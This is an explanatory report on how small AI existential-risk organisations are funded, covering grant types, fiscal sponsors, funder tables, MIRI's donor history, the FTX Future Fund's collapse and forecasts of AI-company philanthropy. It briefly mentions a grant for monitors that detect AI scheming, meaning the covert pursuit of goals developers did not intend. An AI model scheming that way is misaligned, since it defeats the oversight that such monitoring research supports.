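# How small organisations working on AI existential risk are funded

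## Who pays for small AI risk groups, and with what kinds of grant

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to direct its own future. This could happen through loss of control, in which AI systems become broadly more capable than people and pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Small organisations do much of the work on this risk. Here, the term covers groups of roughly one to thirty people, including individual researchers without a legal entity. Some run experiments on AI models to learn what the models can do and whether their training has gone wrong. Others write policy proposals, train newcomers, or run the offices and websites that the rest of the field uses. Nearly all of them depend on donations, and most of the money comes from a few donors.

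They depend on gifts partly because they have so little to sell. If a group works out how to detect a dangerous model and publishes the method, everyone benefits and no one in particular has a reason to pay. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for people who want to start AI safety organisations, warns founders that revenue is a poor guide even for those who set up a company, since it need not track the good the company does. (Coefficient Giving is the largest funder in the field. Until November 2025 it went by the name Open Philanthropy.)

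AI companies are the customers with the most money, but many groups refuse it because they study those companies. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI agents and now has more than thirty people, has accepted no funding from AI companies and also turns away donations from employees of the leading ones. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, refuses money from any for-profit organisation. Groups differ in what else they accept. METR uses large amounts of free model access from the companies and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. The research non-profit FAR.AI explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it relies on philanthropy to stay independent. It also sells consulting to AI developers, and charges them so that charitable money does not subsidise private firms. Epoch AI's *Support us* describes its funding as mostly grants and donations, plus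 contracts with Google and a British government department.

Refusing money from AI companies makes it harder for a group to hire, because those companies compete for the same staff. Barnes points out in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who could otherwise work at an AI company, because the safety arguments it has to follow are growing steadily more technical. Philanthropic funding is not fully independent of the industry either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the fortunes of two of the field's main donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are heavily exposed to AI. If so, a fall in AI share prices would affect even groups that have never taken money from an AI company.

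### Kinds of grant

*General support* is money that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, including rent, new hires and research that was not planned when the grant began. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from an online grant platform, reports that in 2025 Coefficient Giving gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million of general support over three years. Few small organisations receive that much, but groups with a long record can. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI over three years, more than double what Coefficient had given Epoch in the previous four.

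A *project grant* pays for a stated piece of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, runs a fund that makes such grants. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients sharing more than $5 million, an average of a little under half a million dollars each. One was Apollo Research, for building monitors that detect scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend. In a 2026 call on multi-agent safety that Manifund describes, Schmidt Sciences and its partners offered up to $300,000, or up to $1 million in a higher tier, for one to two years of work. The Foresight Institute's typical grant was $30,000 to $100,000. Project grants usually come with conditions. Foresight required recipients to release all their work as open source and let them spend no more than 10% on overheads, which makes it hard for a group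 to cover its rent between projects.

Some grants go to individuals, such as the *career transition grant*, which covers one person's living costs while they move into AI safety work. BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* lists a range of $20,000 to $200,000, and the 84 grants so far average about $63,000. Recipients must work on the transition full time, send weekly updates, and return any unspent money when they find a job. BlueDot generally will not pay for a master's degree or a doctorate, and it cannot send money to about two dozen countries, including China and India.

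A *seed grant* starts an organisation or tests a project, but funders use the term for very different amounts. BlueDot's seed grants range from $20,000 to $200,000 for the first six to twelve months, and average about $79,000 by the totals in BlueDot Impact's *Grants*. Coefficient's 2026 call for founders uses "seed" for grants of $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months. BlueDot's seed grants would fall at or below the bottom of Coefficient's "pre-seed" band, which runs from $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months.

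Funders also differ in how they find recipients. In a *request for proposals*, a funder chooses a topic and invites applications on it. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) sought proposals on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer. It offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and promised final decisions within eight weeks. In *regranting*, a funder gives a budget to someone who knows the field, called a regrantor, who makes grants from it on their own judgement. Manifund (2025) gave its regrantors $100,000 or more each, to distribute mostly in grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) compares them to part-time programme officers. Donors who back a regrantor have no veto over the grants, and Manifund keeps 5% of their donations.

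Three other forms of support, matching pledges, prizes and compute credits, are worth less to a small group than their stated value. A donor who makes a *matching pledge* promises money on condition that others give too. Tallinn has pledged at least $5 million towards a prize for safety inspections between AI companies, plus another $5 million at a rate of $1 for every $2 from other funders. The prize can reach $20 million only if other funders put in $10 million. A *prize* arrives after the work is done, so the winner needs another way to fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs the inspection prize, will also consider ordinary grants to groups preparing an inspection. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that accept correction, awards smaller prizes for work already published and had paid out $75,000 in this way by the end of September 2026.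 *Compute credits* give a group free use of a company's machines or models, but can't be used to pay salaries. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 of credits on the company's own service, for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download.

### Fiscal sponsors

Many of these groups are not charities, which makes them ineligible for a lot of funding in the United States. Private foundations often require that a grant go to a public charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. So do donor-advised funds, the accounts from which many wealthy people give. Registration is slow and expensive, and hardly worth it for a one-year project. A group can instead use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers the grant on the project's behalf.

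Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes two common kinds of fiscal sponsorship. Under the comprehensive kind, Model A, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor, which employs the project's staff, runs payroll and accounts, and carries the liability. The sponsor typically charges 10 to 15% of donations for this. Under Model C, the project stays separate and does its own paperwork, and the sponsor funds it through formal grants and charges 4 to 9%.

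Sponsors that specialise in AI safety charge less than the usual comprehensive rate. Ashgro's *FAQs* gives a range of 5 to 10% of a project's revenue for Model A. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* lists a fee of about 7% of spending and a minimum project spend of $100,000 a year. Some established groups also use sponsors. IAPS, for example, operates under the charity Rethink Priorities and answers to its board.

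Besides charging a fee, a sponsor under Model A owns the project's money and has the last word on spending. If the sponsor gets into financial trouble, the project may lose funds it raised itself. A sponsored project must also follow the rules for charities, so it may not support candidates for office and may lobby for legislation only to a limited extent, which matters for a group that wants AI regulated. Some funders offer a way to support projects that have no sponsor. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* argues that many of the best small grants go to people without charitable status, and that donors can reach them through Manifund without each recipient having to find a sponsor.

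### How long $300,000 lasts

Runway is the number of months an organisation can operate on the money it holds. For example, three researchers in the United States might have just received $300,000 and work under a sponsor that charges 7% of spending, as Convergence does. The other figures are illustrative: salaries of $90,000 each, payroll costs (the employer's taxes and insurance) at a fifth of salaries, and $3,000 a month for compute.

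| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Three salaries | $270,000 |
| Payroll costs | $54,000 |
| Compute | $36,000 |
| Sponsor's fee, 7% of the above | $25,200 |
| **Total** | **$385,200** |

The group spends $32,100 a month, so the grant lasts a little over nine months, with nothing set aside for an office, travel or closing down. The fee equals about three weeks of spending, and free compute would extend the grant by roughly a month. Pay makes far more difference than either. If each person earned $160,000, the amount Schmidt Sciences offers fellows at its AI institute for 2027, the same grant would last five and a half months.

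A group with a nine-month grant also has to seek its next one early, because funders take time to decide. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. A group relying on such a round would have to apply by the end of its fourth month, when it may have few results from the first grant. Other funders are quicker. BlueDot decides on seed grants in about four weeks, and Coefficient promises to answer applications to its calls on training and events within three months.

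### The funders in November 2026

Manifund, itself one of the funders, compiled the following figures as of 1 November 2026. They cover all AI safety giving, including grants to large organisations. "General applications" means that a group may propose work of its own choosing, at any time or in regular rounds.

| Funder | Behind it | 2025 ($m) | Expected 2026 ($m) | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
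| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also invests | 30 | 100 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | Pool of over a dozen donors | not given | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 | Yes |
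| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 15 | 40 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient and others | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | not given | 10 | Yes |
| Manifund | Donors on its platform | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Yes |
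| **Total** | | **566** | **1,852** | |

The six funders that take general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Three quarters of the $142 million comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, which both rely on panels of evaluators. The same six gave about $42 million in 2025, a little over 7% of the recorded money. The amount open to an unknown group would therefore more than triple in a year, but the six funders' share of the total would barely change. Coefficient supplies more than half of the 2026 total, and without it the six funders' share would be 17%.

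Many of these figures are uncertain. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum that also covers other causes, such as animal welfare. Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest grants, including $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. Some money is also counted twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants, or when the Tactical Opportunities Fund gives through Manifund. These problems make little difference to the open share, which would still be under 10% if every closed funder except Coefficient gave only half of what Manifund expects.

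A more serious objection is that funders that take no general applications may still take applications for specific kinds of work. Astralis and Macroscopic both have a "No" in the table, yet they ran the call on middle powers together. Coefficient had calls open in November for training programmes, events and new organisations, and one of its teams takes a general application for work that fits none of them. The 8% is best read as the share held by funders that routinely consider a group's own idea. It doesn't measure a group's chances of getting a grant, which can be poor even when a funder is open to applications. For example, grantmaking.ai, a new project housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for a $1 million round in 2026 and funded 33.

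Some funders are closed to applications partly because they are short of staff. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, explains that Coefficient closed one of its open calls so that its grantmakers could look for founders themselves, which takes far more staff time per dollar. When a commenter asked why well-regarded groups were still short of money, Muehlhauser replied that some were trying to diversify away from Coefficient, and that others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard for funding. Others had plans that had grown since they were funded, or were waiting in a queue that nobody had time to work through.

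The table also predates what may become the largest source of funding. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). It is unknown how much will go to AI safety. Many of the company's employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and METR's current rules would prevent it from accepting their gifts even then.

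## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: living on individual donors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, before any of today's large AI safety funders existed. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013. According to MIRI's own history, its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It later ran conferences, then spent about a decade mainly on technical research into how to make such an AI safe. It now campaigns for governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Private donors paid for most of this work. MIRI's *Top Contributors* counts 4,813 contributors over the years, though a handful of them gave most of the money.

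### The first backers

The institute began accepting donations in April 2001, once it had tax-exempt status. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* describes two early matching campaigns. In the winter of 2005–06, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched gifts up to $100,000. Five years later, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, matched gifts up to $125,000. An outsider who expected to find mostly small gifts later studied the institute's tax filings. The resulting study, *SIAI* (2011), attributes most of the institute's income to Thiel and a few other large donors, three of whom gave a combined $323,000 in 2007.

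The institute was cheap to run. It spent $645,000 in 2010, according to the filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. In early 2011 its staff told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000 a year. Visiting fellows got room and board, and some also got $1,500 a month.

The institute also had small reserves. In November 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, more than two months' spending at the 2010 rate. The institute recovered some of the money through legal action and put the intern in charge of compliance. At the end of 2010 its reserves would cover about eight months of spending.

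For a few years the institute earned money from its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which began charging for entry in 2008 and made a surplus in 2010. In 2011 services, including the Summit, brought in $282,000, or 30% of the institute's income. At the end of 2012 it sold the Summit to Singularity University and turned to research, and its service income fell to $1,203 the next year. From then on it depended almost entirely on donors who had come to share its worries, often through the writing of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. At least four of the major donors of 2013 had first come across the institute through his *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction.

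Small donors could support a small research group but not much growth. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* reports that 251 people gave $589,248 towards a $750,000 goal in the 2016 fundraiser. This was the institute's second-biggest fundraiser up to then, and the money would have paid for about four months' work.

### Open Philanthropy's grants, 2016 to 2020

In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 for one year, the largest grant the institute had received (MIRI, 2016). Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but chose the smaller sum after an unusually thorough review.

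Open Philanthropy asked the institute for its best recent results and received five. All belonged to a programme called agent foundations, which studies mathematically how an ideal reasoner should think and act. Four dealt with assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. Eight academics and four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, reviewed the work. Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme.

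The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the programme was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. AI has since advanced through deep learning. Open Philanthropy also worried that the institute's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject, and that its staff had little practical experience of machine learning.

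Open Philanthropy gave money anyway, partly because it doubted its own verdict. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic. The institute had also been early to explain in detail why it is hard to give an AI the right values, and its senior staff had put much time into the review. Open Philanthropy thought it could justify any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose $500,000 as the best signal of its attitude.

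| Date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year, with a strong chance of renewal |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | General support over three years |
| 2018 | $150,000 | Project grant for stipends to people moving into AI safety |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | General support over two years, including a top-up that November |
| April 2020 | $7,703,750 | General support over two years |
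| **Total** | **$14,756,250** | |

The increase in 2017 was largely due to a single review. The academics had not seen one of the five results submitted in 2016, on "logical induction", because it was unpublished and the institute had asked for confidentiality. After its release, a very highly regarded machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety reviewed it very favourably. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Open Philanthropy explains that its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but that it now saw a stronger case that the research might prove extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field by then, so a large grant to the institute would look less like a special endorsement. It now aimed to cover about half of the institute's budget.

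A committee set the amounts of the 2019 and 2020 grants by combining its members' judgments. In both years, Open Philanthropy described the pros and cons as much the same as before. Together with money still to come from the 2019 grant, the 2020 grant gave the institute $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budget. The yearly sum had grown almost ninefold since 2016, although Open Philanthropy's published view of the research had barely changed since 2017.

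MIRI (2020) credited $1.46 million of the 2020 grant to Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX who had agreed to fund grants jointly with Open Philanthropy. Delo then faced legal charges, and the partnership ended before he had paid anything. The institute lost nothing because richer donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied the money instead, according to an update to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (Karnofsky, 2019).

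### Cryptocurrency and the reserves

The institute was early to accept cryptocurrency, deciding in late 2013 to take XRP as well as Bitcoin. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* reported the gift from Jed McCaleb that followed. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced two far larger gifts, made during that year's boom. An anonymous investor gave tokens that the institute sold for $15.6 million, and Buterin, the inventor of the Ethereum network, gave ether worth $4.4 million. Together, these two gifts made up 78% of the institute's income that year.

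The anonymous donor allowed the institute to spend no more than $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024. The remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025.

The tax filings show how much this changed the institute's position. In the table below, runway is net assets divided by that year's spending.

| Year | Income ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) | Runway (months) |
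|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 8 |
| 2011 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 2012 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 2013 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 30 |
| 2014 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 28 |
| 2015 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 16 |
| 2016 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 21 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 | 43 |
| 2018 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.9 | 29 |
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 17 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 15 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 | 52 |
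| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 | 54 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 34 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 28 |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 overstate what the institute could use immediately, because the donor's condition still kept it from spending much of the money. Even so, it could afford to go six years after 2019 without a public fundraiser. From 2022 to 2024 it spent $18.7 million and took in $5.3 million. In 2024 it received slightly more from its investments ($619,000) than from donations ($596,000).

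Around 2022 the institute turned away from technical research because it had concluded that nobody would solve the problem before AI companies built smarter-than-human systems. It built up one team to warn the public and another to work out how governments could stop the race to build them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list in 2025 but cost the institute far more than it brought in.

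### The return to fundraising in 2025

The institute aims to hold two years' spending in reserve. In December 2025 it expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, which left it $6 million short of that aim (MIRI, 2025). It set a fundraising target of $6 million, with a more ambitious one of $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match the first $1.6 million dollar for dollar, but only for donations received by the end of the year.

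Staff did not know whether people who had funded MIRI's research in 2019 would also fund communications and policy work, and *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) had already raised the possibility that they would not be interested. About 350 donors gave $1.8 million, which secured the whole match and brought the total to $3.4 million. This was 57% of the target, but it was still the institute's largest fundraiser ever. Returning donors supplied 62% of the money, so a good number of them had accepted the change of direction. Seventy-one percent of the donations arrived on or after 25 December, and almost a third arrived on the last day.

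On these results alone, the institute would have started 2026 with about 20 months' runway. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million in January to complete the $6 million goal, and that Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Together they gave about seven times as much as the 350 donors had. Reserves roughly tripled, to more than three years of spending at the planned rate.

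### What this way of funding allows, and what it costs

Donors who share a group's outlook will fund work that few others would. Open Philanthropy noted in 2016 that the institute was likely to get less money from traditional sources than most research Open Philanthropy could support. The institute continued its work on agent foundations after a poor review, and later dropped most of its research altogether. A university department that relied on project grants would have struggled to do either. But the institute paid for the move away from research with savings from 2021, and its donors had their first real chance to decide whether to fund the new direction in 2025.

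Donors and organisations can also stop sharing an outlook. Peter Thiel's foundation gave the institute $1.6 million in all, and MIRI now lists it among past contributors. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, Thiel described the modern Antichrist in a September 2025 talk as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. The institute had long had other backers by then, so the break with its best-known early donor did it little financial harm.

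Uneven income is a more persistent problem. In 2021 alone, the institute received 39% of its income for the fifteen years to 2024. Institutional grants can also fall short. In 2020 it expected $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, and got $300,000. Having many donors helps less than it might, because their fortunes tend to rise and fall together. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names twelve donors of at least $500,000, five of them cryptocurrency investors or developers. The institute suspects that a fall in cryptocurrency prices held back its 2025 fundraiser.

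Without its reserves, the institute would have had to make deep cuts in 2022 or ask its donors for more money while it was changing its plans. The money it held for 2024 could have paid for another group's work in 2021, but holding reserves is easier to justify when the next large gift may be years away.

Reserves also reduce the time staff spend on fundraising. In 2016 Soares, then executive director, told Open Philanthropy that he would stop spending extra time on fundraising only once the institute had a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves. At the time it had a budget of about $2 million a year and a little over one year of reserves. After the shortfall in December 2025, its leaders expected to spend much of 2026 raising money, until the two large gifts made that unnecessary.

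Outside review is the weakest part of this funding model. Accountants have examined the institute's finances every year since 2012, with full audits since 2016, but they do not judge research, and individual donors seldom have the time or training to. In 2018 the institute also stopped publishing most new research by default, for fear that others would misuse it, so outsiders had less to judge as its budget grew.

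The institute itself argues that brief outside review would not tell donors much. Before Open Philanthropy's review in 2016, it predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not the institute had made real progress. The reviews came out much as predicted. If the institute was right, donors had no practical way to tell its good years from its bad ones and had to trust its people. But the praise for logical induction a year later suggests that the institute was too pessimistic, and that the right expert could recognise strong work once it was public.

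The institute's newer work is easier for outsiders to see, but not necessarily to judge. In its 2025 appeal, the institute said it was too early to be confident about the book's effect. The people it wanted to hire included someone to measure which of its arguments and communications were working.

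## The FTX Future Fund: what happens when a donor's wealth disappears

The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in late February 2022 and stopped operating on 10 November, when its team resigned. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then one of the best-known donors in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of the fund's grantees were individuals or new projects that had not had time to build up savings like those that got the Machine Intelligence Research Institute through its lean years.

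### What the fund paid for

In 2022 the Future Fund wanted to find out how to give away a lot of money quickly, so it tried several methods at once. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its first public update. AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money.

| Who chose the grants | All grants | All money ($m) | AI grants | AI money ($m) |
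|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | 31 | 60 | 11 |
| Staff, from an open call | 69 | 26 | 15 | 5 |
| Staff, by their own search | 25 | 73 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **262** | **132** | **76** | **20** |

The AI figures for the staff's own search are the total minus the other two rows. The amounts for all grants add up to slightly less than $132 million because of rounding. Regrantors made most of the AI grants and supplied more than half of the AI money.

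The Future Fund began with 21 regrantors and soon had more than 100. It set aside over $100 million for them to spend in about six months, in budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Staff checked each grant the regrantors proposed mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually answered within 72 hours. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, while a few had spent everything and received more. The fund's open call drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and 4% of them were funded. The open call took more than twice as much staff time per dollar as regranting, and staff had no plans to repeat it soon.

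Some of the AI grants went to individuals. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for research on AI safety, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 each for summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Research groups received larger grants. Lionel Levine's group at Cornell University received $1.5 million for theoretical work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Ought received $5 million through a regrantor to build Elicit, an AI research assistant.

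The fund's commitments had grown to about $160 million by September. Its staff were pleased with regranting and expected to continue it in some form after the trial ended that autumn.

### November 2022

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, held much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, and within a week the exchange had stopped paying them.

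The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues said they could no longer process grants and had fundamental questions about whether the business behind the fund was legitimate. They expected there to be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers.

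In comments under the letter, former Alameda staff argued about how much warning there had been. One described a man who had shown a flagrant disregard for legal safeguards as early as 2018, when a group of staff left the firm. Another thought accounts of that split were exaggerated. Even if the harsher account is right, it was mostly private knowledge, and an applicant for a $40,000 grant had no way to audit an exchange.

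The fund's staff had counted its speed as a success, and that speed made its promises easy to rely on. In one case, a regrantor found a law student with a pending job offer from a law firm, and the fund approved a grant within 24 hours so the student could work on biosecurity instead. People who had made similar choices because they were promised a grant, and had not yet been paid, now had to find the money elsewhere.

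Other funders offered help, but less than had been lost. Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply to it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directed groups that needed money urgently to its Speculation Grants, which it makes quickly between its main rounds. Nonlinear, a small non-profit, offered bridging grants of under $10,000. But Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new commitments on long-term risks, including AI, while it worked out how the loss affected its own funding standards. The remaining funders now had more applicants but no more money, so groups that had never dealt with FTX were competing with its former grantees.

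### Why FTX's creditors could reclaim a grant already spent

Grantees who had been paid might instead have to return the money. When a company goes bankrupt, the people who run its estate gather its assets and divide them among its creditors, in this case mainly FTX's customers. American law also lets them undo some payments the company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and some state laws reach back further. They can do so if the company made the payment to cheat its creditors, or if it was already insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return.

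A bankrupt company's estate can demand the return of money the company paid out before it failed, which is known as a clawback. A supplier can respond that it acted in good faith and delivered something worth the price, but a charity usually can't, even if it knew nothing of the fraud, because a donor gets nothing back for a gift. Having already spent the money on salaries doesn't protect the charity either, since the estate can claim an equal sum instead. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months when FTX filed for bankruptcy, so all its grants fell within the two years before the filing that a clawback can cover.

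Suppose the three researchers from the earlier example had received their $300,000 from the Future Fund in March 2022. They would have spent all of it by the end of the year. If the FTX estate had then demanded the full amount back, they would have had to raise another nine months' worth of spending, none of which would have paid for research. Their next donor would in effect have been compensating FTX's customers. The estate had to pay lawyers for each claim, so it had little reason to pursue the smallest grants. But grantees could not be sure of that in November 2022, and the uncertainty alone made it risky to spend what they had left.

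The Alignment Research Center, a small group that Paul Christiano founded and whose evaluation team later became METR, announced that it would return its $1.25 million grant. It said the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, whatever the law required. Only a group that still had the money or could replace it was able to do this.

Effective Ventures, a pair of linked charities in Britain and the United States, settled with the estate instead. It paid about $26.8 million, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Effective Ventures was much larger than the groups followed here, but it was the legal home of several projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. A claim against such a sponsor threatens every project it houses, including those that never sought FTX money. The estate also sought money back from Lightcone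 Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong.

Some of the money for FTX's creditors came from its stake in the AI company Anthropic. FTX had bought the stake for $500 million, and in 2024 the estate sold it for about $1.3 billion.

### The money expected from AI companies

Four years after the collapse, charities are again preparing for a large amount of money from one young industry. The most widely read forecast comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of shares at the prices of May 2026:

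- The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, then valued at $850 billion, which comes to about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed that they owned 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which gives about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees had set aside, or would set aside, about $60 billion for charity, encouraged by a company scheme that matches their gifts.

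These total $370 billion, and if the owners gave away a tenth each year, they would give $37 billion. The upper end of the forecast, about $100 billion a year, assumes that both companies double in value and that donors give 15% a year because they are especially worried about AI.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, gave a similar figure of "$40-ish billion" a year in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He was applying Ransohoff's assumption of 10% a year, so his figure is not an independent estimate. At a debate that July, recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger called the numbers reasonable as rough orders of magnitude but warned that they depend on the valuations of two volatile companies. Fortune (2026) cites a Forbes estimate of roughly $300 billion flowing into philanthropy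 over several years.

The rate of giving matters as much as the share price. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University who debated Berger, pointed out that even in earlier booms the wealthy gave only about 1 to 1.5% a year. *What if the third wave is a puddle*, a sceptical reply to Ransohoff, uses 1.2% for the very rich. The table compares the published forecasts with what Ransohoff's $370 billion would yield on other assumptions.

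| Assumption | Assets ($bn) | Given each year | Giving per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransohoff, low | 370 | 10% | 37 |
| Ransohoff, high | 740 | 15% | 111, rounded down to about 100 |
| Berger | 400 | 10% | 40 |
| Payout required of private foundations | 370 | 5% | 18.5 |
| Past giving by the very rich | 370 | 1.2% | 4.4 |
| Valuations fall by 80% | 74 | 10% | 7.4 |

The estimate in the 1.2% row is probably too low. That rate compares gifts with everything rich people own, whereas most of Ransohoff's $370 billion already belongs to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. If the foundation alone paid out 5% a year, it would give $11 billion annually. Reich also thought the forecast could be too low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have a strong reason to spend before it does.

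These figures cover giving to all causes. Manifund estimates total AI safety giving in 2026 at $1.85 billion, or 5% of Ransohoff's low figure, so even a modest share of the new money would change the field. But nobody knows how large that share will be. Berger expects historically large increases for AI safety, but expects well under half of the new money to follow the advice of organisations such as Coefficient. Campaigners for other causes are already courting the same donors. Fortune describes a farm-animal campaign that raised $2.3 million and whose backers held informal dinners at AI companies.

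### Anthropic's flotation

The forecast became more concrete in November 2026, when Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so the founders' $112 billion pledge implies that they owned a little over 9%. Ransohoff had assumed too large a stake and, by a wider margin, too low a price.

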